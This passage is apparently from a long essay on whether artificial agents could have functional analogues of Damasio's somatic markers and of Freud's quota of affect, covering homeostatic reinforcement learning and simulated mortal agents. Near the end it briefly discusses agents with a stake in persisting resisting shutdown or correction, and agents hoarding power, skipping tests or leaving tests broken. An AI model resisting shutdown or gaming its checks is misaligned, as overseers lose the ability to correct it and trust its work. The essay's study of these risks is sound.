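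This is a good objection to the idea that a bodiless system could acquire markers the way people do, but the premise is about what the pattern does once it exists. Suppose engineers train a robot until it learns which tasks overheat its motors, then copy its network into a program without motors. The copy will avoid the same tasks through the same internal steps, although it has never had a body. However, it can't correct its markers, because it has no motors to test its predictions against.

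Another reason Damasio ties markers to the body is that they "relate to body-state structure and regulation" even when they arise only in the brain's representation of the body. Personal and social situations often bring reward or punishment, and with them pain, pleasure and changes in homeostasis (keeping internal variables within the range a system needs to continue to exist or work). The brain represents all of these through the areas that map the body. Damasio suspects that markers first evolved for choices that directly affected survival and were later used in more abstract ones.

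On this view, a marker is negative because it stands for a condition that is bad for the creature, and the body supplies that valence. The second premise leaves this out. A link and a pattern may be enough to bias a choice, but they don't explain why the bias amounts to a judgement that the option is bad for the one choosing.

In *Two Myths About Somatic Markers*, the philosophers Linquist and Bartol break the mechanism into six features. A program can certainly have two of them, learned associations and biases, and it could have a third, valence, if something made its states good or bad for it. The fourth, a set of particular brain regions, would exclude every machine, so it doesn't help settle whether a marker needs a body. A program without a body can't have the fifth, bodily changes. The sixth, an as-if version that runs without those changes, is also a problem, because it needs bodily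 changes to stand in for.

Linquist and Bartol also count at least 38 versions of the somatic marker hypothesis. The versions differ over whether markers are necessary or just helpful, whether they improve speed or accuracy, and at which stage of a decision they act. They interpret the evidence to mean that markers, if they act at all, probably alert people that a decision is needed or move them to carry it out, and play little part in comparing the options. If they are right, the artificial counterpart of a marker would be closer to Simon's interrupt than to a label on an option.

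### What the pattern would represent

Colombetti (2008), in *The Somatic Marker Hypotheses*, notes that Damasio says as-if loops can misrepresent the body, so that the brain in effect treats a calm body as an aroused one. A pattern can misrepresent only if there is something it is supposed to represent, so the third premise depends on what a pattern in a bodiless system would represent.

Training could leave a network with a burst of activation that occurs whenever a certain option comes up and makes the network avoid that option. The burst would bias the network's decisions, but it might not represent anything, in which case there would be no reason to call it somatic.

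In a language model, the pattern might represent human bodies. The model has learned from many descriptions of racing hearts and sinking stomachs, and it may activate a related pattern when it reads about a nervous investor. That pattern would represent the investor's body, just as a sentiment classifier's signal represents the sentiment of the text.

The pattern could also represent an outcome in the world, such as a lost game or an angry customer. It can then be right or wrong, and very useful, but it is an ordinary forecast.

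The closest match to Damasio's idea is a pattern that represents the agent's own condition, such as its remaining battery charge or memory. The agent can be mistaken about its condition, and will stop working if that condition gets bad enough. Whether having such a condition amounts to having a body depends partly on how strictly we define "body".

The third premise is therefore plainly true if any pattern counts, but much less obviously true if the pattern has to represent a condition of the agent itself.

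### Marker or value estimate

If a somatic marker must refer to a body, an agent without a body can't have one, and the argument's third premise is false. If it doesn't have to, the premise is true, but a marker may be no more than a learned value estimate.

The forecast of later rewards, V(s), becomes a value estimate for a single option when it also depends on the option a that the agent chooses:

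Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | s, a].

An agent that prefers the option with the highest Q has learned from experience to mark options as good or bad before it chooses.

A marker involves two steps. Considering option a in situation s reactivates a pattern, p(s, a), which represents a condition of the agent. The goodness or badness of that condition, g, then biases the choice. But g(p(s, a)) is still a number that depends only on s and a, so someone who saw only the agent's choices couldn't tell whether the agent computed that number in one step or two.

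The neuroscientist Rolls proposes in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* that the orbitofrontal cortex (part of the frontal lobes above the eyes) and the amygdala work out the reward value of what a person sees or tastes, and that their signals can then influence behaviour. On this theory, it would be inefficient and noisy for the brain to then produce a change in the body, measure it and act on the measurement.

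He also argues that bodily changes carry too little information. Heart rate, sweating, breathing and hormone levels can be used to roughly distinguish anger from fear, but not to make much finer distinctions. An injection of adrenaline can make an emotion stronger, but the situation determines which emotion it is. In one experiment, people injected with adrenaline became angry with an actor who insulted their parents, and happy with one who played with a hula hoop.

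The as-if loop avoids the noise of a real body. Rolls replies that its defenders must still hold that activity in the brain's body map is necessary for the emotion or the decision, since otherwise nothing would be left of the hypothesis. One could test this in patients with damage to the areas that map the body. Researchers have found that patients with more damage there report greater impairment of their emotions, which gives Damasio some support. But Rolls points out that the damage was often in or near the insula and may have disrupted the orbitofrontal cortex just in front of it. The finding also concerns reported emotions, so it is only indirect evidence about how patients choose.

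Rolls's point about efficiency is stronger for machines than for brains. Evolution often keeps roundabout arrangements, and Damasio's account of survival mechanisms acquiring new uses would explain why the brain has one here. An engineer starting from scratch inherits no such arrangement and needs a reason to add the extra step.

The best reason is that a marker can report the agent's own condition as well as an option's worth. Suppose a delivery robot can take a steep ramp, which would run down its battery, or a crowded corridor, which would make it late. If both routes have a value of −10, the value estimates give no hint that the problems are different. A pattern that represents a low battery could also lead the robot to slow down and look for a charger before it commits itself to the ramp. Effects of this breadth are part of what makes a state resemble an emotion. (Rolls recalls a talk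 in 2000 in which Damasio suggested that markers signal only how intense an emotion is. A marker of that kind couldn't do this job, since a jolt doesn't distinguish a flat battery from a late parcel.)

Rolls's own research suggests an objection to this reply. He and his colleagues found neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of macaques that responded to the taste or sight of food only when the animal was hungry. The effect was specific to the food eaten, so neurons still responded to peanuts after a monkey had eaten its fill of glucose. As people ate their fill of a food, its pleasantness and the activity it produced in the middle part of the orbitofrontal cortex both fell to zero. An ordinary value signal can evidently take the body's condition into account. In the notation above, adding the body's present condition, x, gives Q(s, x, a).

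Still, a value can depend on a condition without representing it. A peanut may have a high value because the monkey is very hungry or because the peanut is unusually good, and the value alone isn't enough to tell which. The computations also differ. In Q(s, x, a), the battery reading is an input that stays the same whichever route the robot considers. In an as-if loop, considering the ramp changes the robot's map of its own condition, so the map shows a low battery while the real battery is full.

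An engineer could test for this by checking whether the map shifts when the robot considers the ramp, and then whether the robot chooses differently when she holds the map at its true reading. If the map never shifts, or if fixing it doesn't change the choice, an ordinary value estimate is the better explanation.

It seems reasonable to say that an agent which passes this test has a functional analogue of a somatic marker, even if its map shows battery charge instead of heartbeat. This amends Damasio's definition by replacing the body with a condition the agent has to regulate. It also weakens the original conclusion, since a system without a body can have markers in the functional sense, but only if it has a condition of its own for them to represent.

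### Four cases to keep apart

People might credit four kinds of system with bodily states. The simplest is a machine with a physical body, such as the delivery robot. Its battery runs down and its motors overheat whether or not its program tracks them. Both of Damasio's loops could work here. Considering a ramp could speed up the robot's cooling fan, which a sensor would register, or it could directly change the robot's internal map of its body. If that map is badly wrong, the robot may stop halfway up the ramp.

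A control program can work in much the same way with a simulated body as with a physical one. The battery becomes a number that the simulator lowers as the robot climbs, but the program still has to sense the charge, can still estimate it wrongly, and stops when it reaches zero. Simulation is therefore a fair way to test whether markers bias choices. But the danger exists only under the simulator's rules, and a researcher can undo any harm by restarting the run.

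A program can regulate an internal variable without having anything that looks like a body. For example, a program that schedules jobs on a server and crashes if it runs out of memory can monitor, predict and control its memory use, though it has no limbs or organs, real or simulated. Damasio and Kingson Man have since proposed machines that regulate their own condition. Something must depend on the variable, however. A number that a programmer names "energy" is only a label if the program runs equally well at every value of it.

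Text that describes a bodily feeling is the case most likely to mislead. A language model asked about a risky investment may write that its stomach tightens, although it has no stomach and learned the phrase from human writing. The sentence can still bias the model's decision, because the model takes its own earlier words as input and may be more likely to advise against the investment after writing about dread. A researcher who looked only at the advice might mistake this bias for the effect of a somatic marker, but the sentence does not report any condition of the model. Feeding a recorded internal signal back into the model just before it chooses would come closer to reactivating a marker, though the signal would still have to represent a condition of the model itself.

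## Regulated internal variables in place of a body

*Grounding Context in Embodied Cognitive Robotics* points out that a robot needs enough energy, working sensors, and motors at the right temperature. According to one proposal, having needs like these is enough to substitute for having a body. An agent that must keep certain internal variables within a range to go on working has a condition that can get better or worse for it, whatever those variables are.

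### The case for vulnerable machines

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, criticise AI engineers for often defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without specifying whose goals these are. They think an agent in an unpredictable world should have self-preservation as its own overarching goal. Living things preserve themselves through homeostasis. In creatures with minds, feelings express how well the body is doing and help regulate behaviour, so a machine with something like homeostasis might gain a source of motivation and a new way to evaluate what it does.

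Man and Damasio propose to start by "introducing vulnerability" into such a machine, where most engineers would protect it with armour or more computing power. *Mind the matter* quotes the passage with approval. Man and Damasio draw on soft robotics, whose engineers have made electronic skins that detect and locate damage. A robot with such a skin could register many small changes in its own condition before anything broke.

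Man and Damasio expect these machines to have equivalents of feeling, to work better across a range of environments, and to help researchers study consciousness. The performance claim is the easiest to test and could be true even if the machines felt nothing.

Damasio has since published a more detailed version of the argument, but he still seems sceptical of present-day AI. One publisher of his *Natural Intelligence and the Logic of Consciousness* (2026) presents the book as a defence of human consciousness as a unique force, and his American publisher writes of AI's "mimicry of the conscious mind". This scepticism is compatible with the argument, since Man and Damasio wanted to improve on machines that only imitate a mind.

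Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), with Damasio as the last author, give the more detailed version in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*. They define an embodied agent as one that is part of its own environment, so events can change its sensors, its means of acting and even the way it decides. The agent is mortal if it can enter a state that no action of its own will get it out of. A character that "dies" in an ordinary training simulation is not mortal in this sense, because the program restarts it.

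Christov-Moore and colleagues treat affect as a change in the agent's forecast of whether it can keep operating. Suppose a delivery robot learns that its only charger has broken. Its battery reading is the same, but the forecast is worse, so the change has negative valence. If the robot can't quickly find a solution, the bad forecast becomes stress, which signals that the robot should revise its plans or its model of the world. This state is more than a battery reading because it concerns the agent's future and affects how much the agent learns. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiment of its own.

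### How a deficit changes what an outcome is worth

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, had already worked out the mathematics of a simpler version. They describe an animal's internal condition, H, as a list of variables such as temperature and blood glucose. Each variable hᵢ has a set point hᵢ*, which is its ideal value. The drive, D, measures how far the animal is from all its set points together:

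D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m).

The numbers n and m control how steeply the drive grows. If an outcome changes the variables by K, its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K).

If a robot regulates only its battery charge, and n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the square of the charge deficit. The table shows what one more unit of charge is worth.

| Deficit before charging | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
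|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The same unit of charge is worth five times as much at a deficit of 3 as at a deficit of 1. When the battery is already at its set point, another unit is a small punishment. The formula is one possible explanation for why neurons in Rolls's macaques stopped responding to a food once the animals had eaten their fill of it.

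Needs also interact. If the robot's motors are also 3 units too hot, the first unit of charge is worth only about 2.9 instead of 5, because the heat accounts for much of the total drive. Keramati and Gutkin wanted this effect, since they hold that one need makes relieving another less rewarding. To get all the effects they wanted, they require n > m > 1. If n and m were equal, a robot with a single need would get the same reward from each unit until it reached the set point.

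An agent that pursues these rewards also keeps itself in good condition, provided that later rewards count for less. This is easiest to see when time moves in steps. Write D₀ for the drive at the start, D₁ for the drive one step later, and so on, with γ as the discount on later rewards. Then

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The left side is the total reward. On the right, the agent cannot change D₀, so it can increase the total only by reducing the sum of its future deviations in the last bracket. The discount is essential because with γ equal to 1, the intermediate terms cancel and only the first and last drives matter. A robot that nearly drained its battery every afternoon and recharged every night would then receive the same total reward as one that kept its battery full all day.

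The theory also explains why animals act before a need arises. In one experiment, researchers gave animals a signal and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature disappeared. On the ninth day, when the signal came without alcohol, the animals' temperature rose above normal. They had evidently learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin simulated agents that could either start a warming response at the signal or do nothing. The agents learned to start warming because this reduced their total deviation from normal temperature over the following day.

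This looks much like a somatic marker, since a learned cue leads to a bodily change that prepares the agent for what is coming. But the simulation does not require the agent's map of its own temperature to change when it considers an option. A learned value that depends on the agent's condition is enough, so by the test in the previous section this is an ordinary value estimate.

The drive is a better functional analogue of emotion than an ordinary reward signal. It evaluates the agent's own condition, comes in degrees, lasts until the need is met, and changes what the agent chooses. In the basic model, though, it acts only by changing how much the agent values outcomes and has no separate effect on attention or memory, so it is closer to hunger than to fear.

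### Agents with simulated bodies

Giving an agent variables with emotional names is much easier than showing that those variables do anything. In *Emotional Responses in Artificial Agent-Based Systems*, Gonçalves (2014) simulated creatures that ate plants, fought one another for energy and died when they ran out. Half of them moved at random and attacked whatever they met. The others had a "desire to feed", which was the empty fraction of their energy store, and a "fear" of each fight, which was the energy they expected to lose to the opponent as a share of the total energy exchanged. They attacked only if this share was at most half.

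When plants held little energy, the simple creatures died out in all 10,000 runs at each of eight world sizes, after 14 to 17 rounds on average. The "emotional" creatures could survive under those conditions, sometimes in large colonies and sometimes in small groups that lasted for a very long time. When plants held more energy, both kinds could survive together.

However, the two kinds of creature differed in several ways. The emotional ones headed for the richest plants nearby, forecast the result of each fight and never took a step that would use up their last unit of energy. Any of these abilities could explain why they survived. The desire to feed did very little in comparison. Gonçalves defined desire as D = 1 − R/C, where R is a creature's energy and C is its capacity, and let the creature move only if (1 − D)C was more than 1. But (1 − D)C equals R, so a creature could move only if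 it had more than one unit of energy. If Gonçalves had deleted the desire and used the energy reading, the creatures would have moved in the same way, though they would no longer have turned pale when hungry.

In *Body-Grounded Perspective Formation and Conative Attunement in Artificial Agents*, Pae (2026) separated knowing about a bodily condition from acting on it. The agent moves on a grid of 225 squares. Its observations are clearer towards the right, and a hidden variable called bodily viability, which it senses only roughly, improves towards the top. The agent receives no reward, but learns to predict what it will observe and how repeating each action would change its viability. Further training, which Pae calls conation, makes the agent prefer actions with better predicted effects on its viability.

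Pae trained 30 complete agents and 30 without conation. Both groups learned to predict the bodily effects well. Later in training, the complete agents spent a median of 69% of their time in the top right of the grid, where both conditions are best, compared with 38% for those without conation. The agents without conation are a little like the patients with ventromedial damage who could say which decks were bad but kept drawing from them. Pae's result is less surprising than the patients' behavior, though, because conation directly trains the agent to act on its predictions.

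A different experiment gives better evidence of a lasting state. Pae stopped further learning, lowered each agent's viability for 20 steps, and tracked a slow-changing part of its network for the next 80 steps. In the complete agents, this part stayed far from its state in an undisturbed run, with a median displacement of 0.25. In a third group of 30 agents, whose errors in predicting the body could not reach this part of the network, the displacement was 0.04. When Pae put the altered states into the agents and gave them identical inputs, the agents processed those inputs differently.

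Something like a mood outlasted its cause, but Pae did not show that it changed the agents' behavior. The equations also don't make low viability slow the agent down or dull its senses, so by the previous section's standard the "body" is close to being only a label. Pae acknowledges that the world is simple and the body is a single number, and does not claim that the agent is conscious.

In *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, Chen and Chen (2026) made the body matter more. Their agent starts with 350 points of health, cannot regain any it loses, and dies at zero. It also becomes more fragile as its health falls. At each encounter, a scripted partner makes a request in either a polite or a businesslike way. The agent can refuse in silence, refuse and appeal for protection, answer and appeal, or answer and propose an exchange. It loses more health by answering than by refusing, but a partner who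 likes the response protects it from the damage it would otherwise suffer that round.

The program then expresses the chosen act in fixed wording, so the agent learns only which of four acts wins protection from which partner, not how to speak. It uses past encounters to estimate its chance of being protected, and works out what protection would be worth to its present body. The drive is how much life expectancy the agent has lost since it was at full health, so its reward depends on how much longer it can expect to live.

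Chen and Chen raised some agents among partners who rewarded appeals that followed polite requests and offers of exchange that followed businesslike ones, and raised others under the reverse rule. After 60 encounters the two groups had learned opposite habits, which carried over to new requests and unfamiliar partners. In two separate sets of 200 agents, the agents lived about 5% to 6% longer as adults, or roughly one and a half extra encounters, when they used everything they had learned than when they ignored who was asking and how.

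Chen and Chen also changed an agent's health while keeping its memories and the request the same. The agent chose differently when its body had about 50 encounters left to live than when it had only one. When they made the decision rule ignore health, this difference shrank by about five percentage points. This is direct evidence that the internal state biases choice, though the effect is small.

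The study has several limits, most of which Chen and Chen state. They tested one set of parameters and one scripted set of partners. The agent's body is represented by a single number that never recovers, and the agent knows in advance how it works. An animal, by contrast, has to learn about a body with many interacting needs and can be badly wrong about it.

### Batteries, budgets and context

Although a software agent has no motors to overheat, it may depend on resources that run out, such as context, the amount of text a language model can take into account at once. The table compares four candidates for the role that bodily variables play in an animal.

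| Variable | What can happen when it runs out | What the agent might do |
|---|---|---|
| Battery charge | The machine stops | Recharge or choose an easier task |
| Computing budget | The run ends, or the agent can consider fewer options | Use cheaper methods |
| Memory | The program crashes or loses records | Delete or compress records |
| Remaining context | Earlier text drops out, or the session ends | Save notes and finish sooner |

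All four can affect whether the agent keeps working, so they pass the most basic test. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest ways to make a simulated agent depend more deeply on such resources. A programmer could limit how much the agent computes at each step, erase some of its memories at random, make its senses less precise as its energy falls, or make it explore more when it is under stress. A shortage would then affect perception, memory and learning together, unlike the drive in the basic homeostatic model.

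A resource counter alone is not enough for an analogue of emotion. A program that switches to a method that uses fewer resources once 80% of its budget is gone is responding to a threshold, as a thermostat does. Suppose instead that a coding agent, as its context runs low, reads fewer files, saves more notes, skips optional tests and accepts the first repair that works. If one internal estimate of the agent's own condition caused all these changes, and they lasted as long as the shortage, the estimate would serve several of the functions of an emotion. It might also make the agent's work worse, for instance by causing it to skip an important test when it still had plenty of context left.

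An experimenter could tell an agent that it has little context left while leaving the real amount unchanged. If the agent hurries, it is responding to what it believes about its condition. But a language model might hurry because it has learned how people write when they are short of time. To check this, the experimenter could give it the same warning about a different agent's context. If it hurries just as much, it is probably responding to the subject of scarcity rather than to an evaluation of its own situation. The experimenter could get stronger evidence by finding the internal signal and holding it steady while leaving the warning in place.

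Researchers have put language models in situations where their survival depends on a resource. Chen and Chen list several, including a simulation by Mohamadi and Yavari (2025) in which four agents lose power every turn. The agents can negotiate and transfer power, and any agent whose power reaches zero shuts down permanently. In a simulation by Masumori and Ikegami (2025), actions use energy and an agent without energy dies. Chen and Chen contrast such agents with a simulated robot that had variables for hunger, thirst and curiosity. Those variables influenced how it learned words, but depleting them did not impair its abilities.

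However, a model that hoards power in such a simulation may be drawing on the many human stories about survival in its training data, so hoarding alone is weak evidence of an affective state.

It is also unclear whether the agent affected by the shortage is the model or the current run. When a language model's context fills up, its weights are unaffected and an operator can open a new session immediately, so the model loses nothing. The run, however, may lose nearly everything it was working with, including its plans and partial results. Saved notes make this boundary less sharp, because a later session can continue the same work. The run is the more sensible unit for judging whether a signal regulates the agent, because the run stops when the context is full.

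### A set point that someone else chose

Suppose an engineer gives a robot a set point of 80% charge. The robot looks for chargers and avoids steep hills. If she changes the number to 5%, it works just as hard to keep its battery nearly empty. A sceptic can conclude that the robot has no stake in its battery, since the charge matters only because the engineer wrote it into a formula. Man and Damasio ask whose goals an agent pursues, and that question then also applies to their own machines.

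One reply is that people didn't choose their set points either. Evolution gave us a body temperature of about 37 degrees, and a freezing person still has something at stake. If needs that originate outside the agent didn't count, human needs wouldn't count.

This reply is right about origins, but a person's needs are facts about the body, and a set point can fit them well or badly. A person whose body began to regulate itself at 27°C would be in serious danger, however well it kept to that target. In Keramati and Gutkin's formula, the drive measures only the distance from the set point, so it would be the same whether the variable reflects a real need or is only a label.

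A stake therefore seems to require that the agent's continued activity depends on the variable, not just that the agent has a target for it. Christov-Moore and colleagues describe agents without set points that seek the greatest variety of future actions and situations. Death would end that variety, so these agents avoid it even though nobody rewards them for surviving. They go straight to food when their energy is low and behave more variably at other times. A designer still chose the principle of seeking variety, but food matters to these agents because of their situation.

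Another experiment that Christov-Moore and colleagues cite further supports the sceptic. Two agents each had to keep their own internal variables in range. Being able to observe its partner's condition did not lead an agent to help. Agents helped only when the designers included the partner's deviation from its range in the agent's own drive. Designers can apparently choose what motivates an agent of this kind by choosing what to include in its drive.

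Chen and Chen tested what happens when consequences don't last. They copied adult agents into three versions of the same future. In the first, damage accumulated until the agent died; in the second, the experimenters restored its health after every encounter; and in the third, its health never changed. Agents in the second and third versions pursued an external score for winning protection. They still used what they had learned about their partners, which raised their score. This shows that an agent can have the same social skills without facing lasting consequences. Harm did not carry over in those two versions because the experimenters designed them that way, so its absence is not a finding about agents.

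The copying also shows how limited death is in such a simulation, since an agent died for good only in its own branch and the saved original could start another. Chen and Chen say their agent is mortal only in a functional sense. They set aside a stronger standard, which their agent does not meet. Living things meet it because they produce and maintain themselves and their needs follow from their own organisation.

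The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that these agents have something to lose in the way an animal does, but it is much weaker against the claim that they have functional analogues of affect. A state can evaluate the agent's condition and change the agent's choices no matter who picked the set point, just as a pacemaker regulates a heartbeat even though an engineer set its rate.

Giving a machine a greater stake could also be unwise because, as Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge, an agent with a motive to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They reply that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable ones may be easier to correct because they share our priorities. Their paper gives no experimental evidence for this, and a shared need to survive can just as easily lead to conflict. A simple set point for battery charge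 is safer in this respect, because a robot has no deficit to correct if someone switches it off with a full battery. But it could still learn to avoid the switch if being turned off usually left its battery flat.

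## Affect as a quantity of energy

Keramati and Gutkin's drive grows with a need and shrinks when the agent meets that need. In the 1890s Sigmund Freud, then a neurologist in Vienna, described a mental quantity that rises and falls in much the same way. He also thought this quantity could move from one idea to another, so a person might be terrified of something harmless because of a fear that was originally about something else.

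### An amount that can leave its idea

Freud treated patients with phobias, obsessions and hysteria, which was then the name for bodily symptoms that no physical illness explained. Many of them remembered trying hard to forget a thought they found unbearable. In *The Defence Neuro-Psychoses* (1894), Freud argues that such an effort can't fully succeed, because a person can't erase the memory or its affect. But the mind can weaken the idea by separating the affect from it. The weakened idea then causes little trouble, but the affect has to go somewhere else.

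In hysteria the affect goes into the body and produces a symptom, which Freud called conversion. In phobias and obsessions it stays in the mind and attaches to another idea. One of his patients, a young mother, was afraid of stabbing her child whenever she saw a sharp knife. Freud traced the fear to an unhappy marriage and to erotic thoughts about other men, which had led her to regard herself as depraved and capable of anything. He held that in such cases the affect keeps its full strength when it attaches to the new idea.

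At the end of the paper he states the assumption behind all this, which is that the mind contains an amount of affect that can increase, decrease, move and discharge, and that spreads over the memory of an idea as an electric charge spreads over a surface. English translators usually call this amount the quota of affect. By 1915 Freud had tied it to instinct. In a passage that Palacio Espasa quotes in *Quota of Affect*, he says it corresponds to an instinct that has become detached from its idea and finds expression, in proportion to its quantity, in "processes which are sensed as affects".

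*Repression*, one of Freud's papers of that year, lists three things that can happen to this quantity. It can disappear without trace, appear as a particular kind of affect, or turn into anxiety. Freud thought its fate mattered more than that of the idea, since the purpose of repression is to avoid displeasure, and forgetting a shameful episode does little to achieve that if the distress remains.

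The stored quota of affect is easily confused with the emotion a person shows. According to Bibliomania's study guide, Freud described ideas in another 1915 paper as charges on memory traces and affects as processes of discharge. The quota is then something like the water in a tank, and the visible emotion is the flow from the tap. An engineer copying the scheme would need to model both the stored amount and the rate of discharge.

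### Pressure, discharge and binding

Freud tried to turn the hypothesis into a physics of nerve cells in *Project for a Scientific Psychology*, which he wrote in 1895 and never published. He supposed that a quantity that obeys the laws of motion distinguishes active cells from resting ones, and that cells take in this quantity, pass it on and tend to get rid of it. In a reflex, for instance, a stimulus brings quantity in and a muscle movement lets it out.

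Hunger is harder to deal with, because a person can't run away from it. A hungry baby screams, which discharges some of the pressure, but its body keeps producing more until someone feeds it. Freud calls an act that stops a need at its source a "specific action." Such acts take effort, so the nervous system has to keep some quantity in reserve. It tends to keep the level low and constant rather than let it fall to zero.

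Freud identified displeasure with a rise in the level and pleasure with discharge. Pleasure is then a fall in a quantity, like the reward in Keramati and Gutkin's formula. But in the same passage he also describes pleasure and displeasure as sensations of the level itself. If someone's tension stayed high but steady all day, she would feel nothing under the first description and be miserable under the second. He later thought that the level of tension probably mattered less than something in the rhythm of its changes. That would at least allow for sexual excitement, a rising tension that people seek out.

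The quantity moves from cell to cell across what Freud called contact-barriers and biologists now call synapses. Each barrier has a resistance, and the current divides among the available paths in inverse proportion to it. If Q is the amount in a cell and Rᵢ is the resistance of path i, the share that takes this path is

qᵢ = Q(1/Rᵢ) / (1/R₁ + 1/R₂ + …).

Nothing gets through a path if its share is smaller than its resistance. Suppose three paths have resistances of 1, 2 and 3 (Freud gave no numbers). An amount of 11 divides into shares of 6, 3 and 2, and the third path stays closed because 2 is less than 3. An amount of 22 gives shares of 12, 6 and 4, so the third path opens. A strong affect can therefore push harder towards the usual actions and also lead to an action that a weak one would not.

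A path also becomes easier to use each time quantity passes along it, which is how Freud explained memory. A charge on a neighbouring cell draws the current towards that cell. The ego, in this early version, is a group of cells that always holds a charge, which it can use to divert the current from a painful memory before much distress follows.

Quantity is free when it runs straight to discharge along the easiest path. It is bound when cells hold a large charge but let only a small current through, as the cells of the ego do. Binding makes thought possible because it lets a person send small amounts along several routes to see where they lead, and save the rest for the action.

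Freud then had to explain why recalling a painful event can cause so much distress when remembering uses very little quantity. He concluded that the memory triggers certain cells that make the body release something, probably a chemical, which raises the level of quantity in the brain. This idea closely resembles Damasio's body loop. Freud's explanation also implies that the distress is new and not a remnant of what the person felt at the time. He cites a patient he calls Emma, whom a shopkeeper had assaulted when she was eight. He believed that remembering the assault years later aroused an affect in her that the assault itself had not.

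Strong affect also makes people choose hastily. Freud noticed this in himself when he was very anxious and fell back on old habits, forgetting to use the telephone recently installed in his home. He reasoned that the ego can bind only so much quantity at once, so the more affect there is, the less a person can reflect before acting.

### A fear at a concert

A case in the 1894 paper illustrates the theory. A young woman was sitting near a man she liked at a concert and began to imagine being married to him. The daydream aroused her, and the arousal brought a slight urge to urinate. Both sensations were familiar to her. But she had resolved to overcome her feelings for this man, and she suddenly became frightened. The urge grew so strong that she had to leave the hall. From then on she dreaded wetting herself in public and felt at ease only near a toilet. The problem did not arise at home.

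In Freud's terms, the daydream raised the quantity, and its conflict with her resolution made the increase unpleasant. The fright then moved from the sexual feeling, which she could not accept, to the urge to urinate, which she could. The quantity was free, since it went straight into flight. If her ego had bound it, she might have stayed in her seat and recognised what had frightened her. Leaving discharged the quantity that evening but did not remove its source, so the fear came back. It also biased her later choices, leading her to avoid company and stay close to a toilet.

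The most persuasive detail is that the same urge had accompanied her daydreams before without making an impression on her. Its intensity changed while its content stayed the same, as one would expect if intensity and content are separate.

However, Freud's *Project* offers a simpler explanation. It describes someone who is thrown from a carriage and afterwards can't bring himself to ride in one. He has learned to fear a situation that once went badly, and the fear has not moved from anywhere else. The woman at the concert had nearly had an embarrassing accident in public, and she may have learned to fear another in the same way. Displacement would be the better explanation if her feelings about the man had lost the intensity that the urge gained, but Freud reports no such loss. He says that treatment almost cured the phobia, which fits either explanation.

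### Five requirements on an internal signal

If affect is a quantity of the kind Freud described, the internal signals of any system that has it should meet five requirements:

1. The signal has a magnitude that can change while its content stays the same.
2. The magnitude persists until something discharges it.
3. It can transfer, so that a loss in one place appears as a gain in another.
4. Action or expression reduces it.
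5. Its effect on choice grows with its amount.

Physicists say that a quantity is conserved if nothing creates or destroys it. Freud's quantity as a whole is not, since the body keeps adding to it and action removes it:

new total = old total + what the body adds − what is discharged.

Conservation applies only to transfers, which move quantity without changing the total. Freud commits himself to this when he writes that a compulsive idea gains what the repressed idea loses. Suppose an unbearable idea carries 8 units and a harmless one carries 1. After a transfer of 6 units, they carry 2 and 7, and the total is still 9. If the harmless idea rose to 7 while the other stayed at 8, the affect would have spread by association rather than moved. The third requirement is the only one that needs strict conservation, and it also best distinguishes Freud's theory from ordinary learning.

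The second requirement needs only the weaker condition that the quantity doesn't leak away. Freud did not always insist even on this. He noted that in healthy people a fear like that of the man in the carriage gradually disappears, and that a recent painful memory usually hurts less each time it returns. The other three requirements do not involve conservation.

A simple program can meet most of the list. Imagine a coding agent that adds one to a counter each time a test fails, tries riskier repairs as the count rises, and resets the counter when a test passes. The count does not depend on which test failed, it lasts until the agent succeeds, and a higher count has a greater effect on what the agent does. But the agent fails the third requirement because it has only one counter, so no amount can move from one problem to another. It would need a separate amount for each problem, and when it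 gave up on one, that amount would have to pass to another. The agent would then try riskier repairs on a file that had never caused any trouble.

The fourth requirement treats action and expression as equivalent, though they can have different results. Freud's hungry baby gets lasting relief only from food, and its scream matters mainly because it brings someone who can help. But Freud and his colleague Josef Breuer thought that talking about a traumatic memory could itself discharge the affect. A designer would have to decide whether expression alone should discharge affect in an agent. If writing a complaint in a log reduced the coding agent's count, the agent might learn to complain and leave the test broken.

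### Quantities without the physics

Psychologists in the twentieth century kept several quantities that resemble Freud's, but usually dropped the claim that they were a form of energy.

Arousal comes closest to the everyday idea of emotional intensity. The adrenaline experiment that Rolls describes suggests that the amount of arousal can be separated from the content of the emotion. But a person's general level of arousal applies to everything they are doing, so one idea can gain arousal without another losing it. Arousal also subsides by itself, and action, such as running, often increases it.

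Spreading activation is a theory of memory in which concepts form a network. When one concept becomes active, some activation passes to its neighbours, so that "doctor" makes "nurse" easier to recall. This resembles the way Freud's current divides among paths, and a more active concept is more likely to influence a decision. In the usual versions, however, a concept doesn't lose activation when it excites another, and all activation soon decays without any action being needed to discharge it.

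In *Attention and Effort* (1973), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman treated attention as a limited capacity that people divide among their activities. A driver who enters difficult traffic may stop talking, because driving now takes the effort that the conversation was using. At any moment, a gain for one task can mean a loss for another, much as in Freud's third requirement. Kahneman thought that total capacity varies with arousal, however, so it is not strictly fixed. Unused capacity also does not build up until a person releases it. Capacity is more like the charge that Freud's ego can direct towards a perception, which Freud called attention, than like affect.

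In 1976 the neuroscientist Karl Pribram and the psychoanalyst Merton Gill instead read the *Project* as a theory of control. The text gives good support for this. In it, a baby who wants the breast compares the image it remembers with what it sees. If the two match only in part, it looks for a movement that will make them match, and it holds back from feeding until they do. The difference between the wished-for state and the perceived one works like the error signal in a thermostat. On this reading, the quantity still has a magnitude, persists until the goal is met, and falls when the right action succeeds. But it doesn't have to be conserved, so closing one gap need not open another.

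| Quantity | Magnitude apart from content | Persists until discharged | Loss here, gain there | Action reduces it | Effect grows with amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
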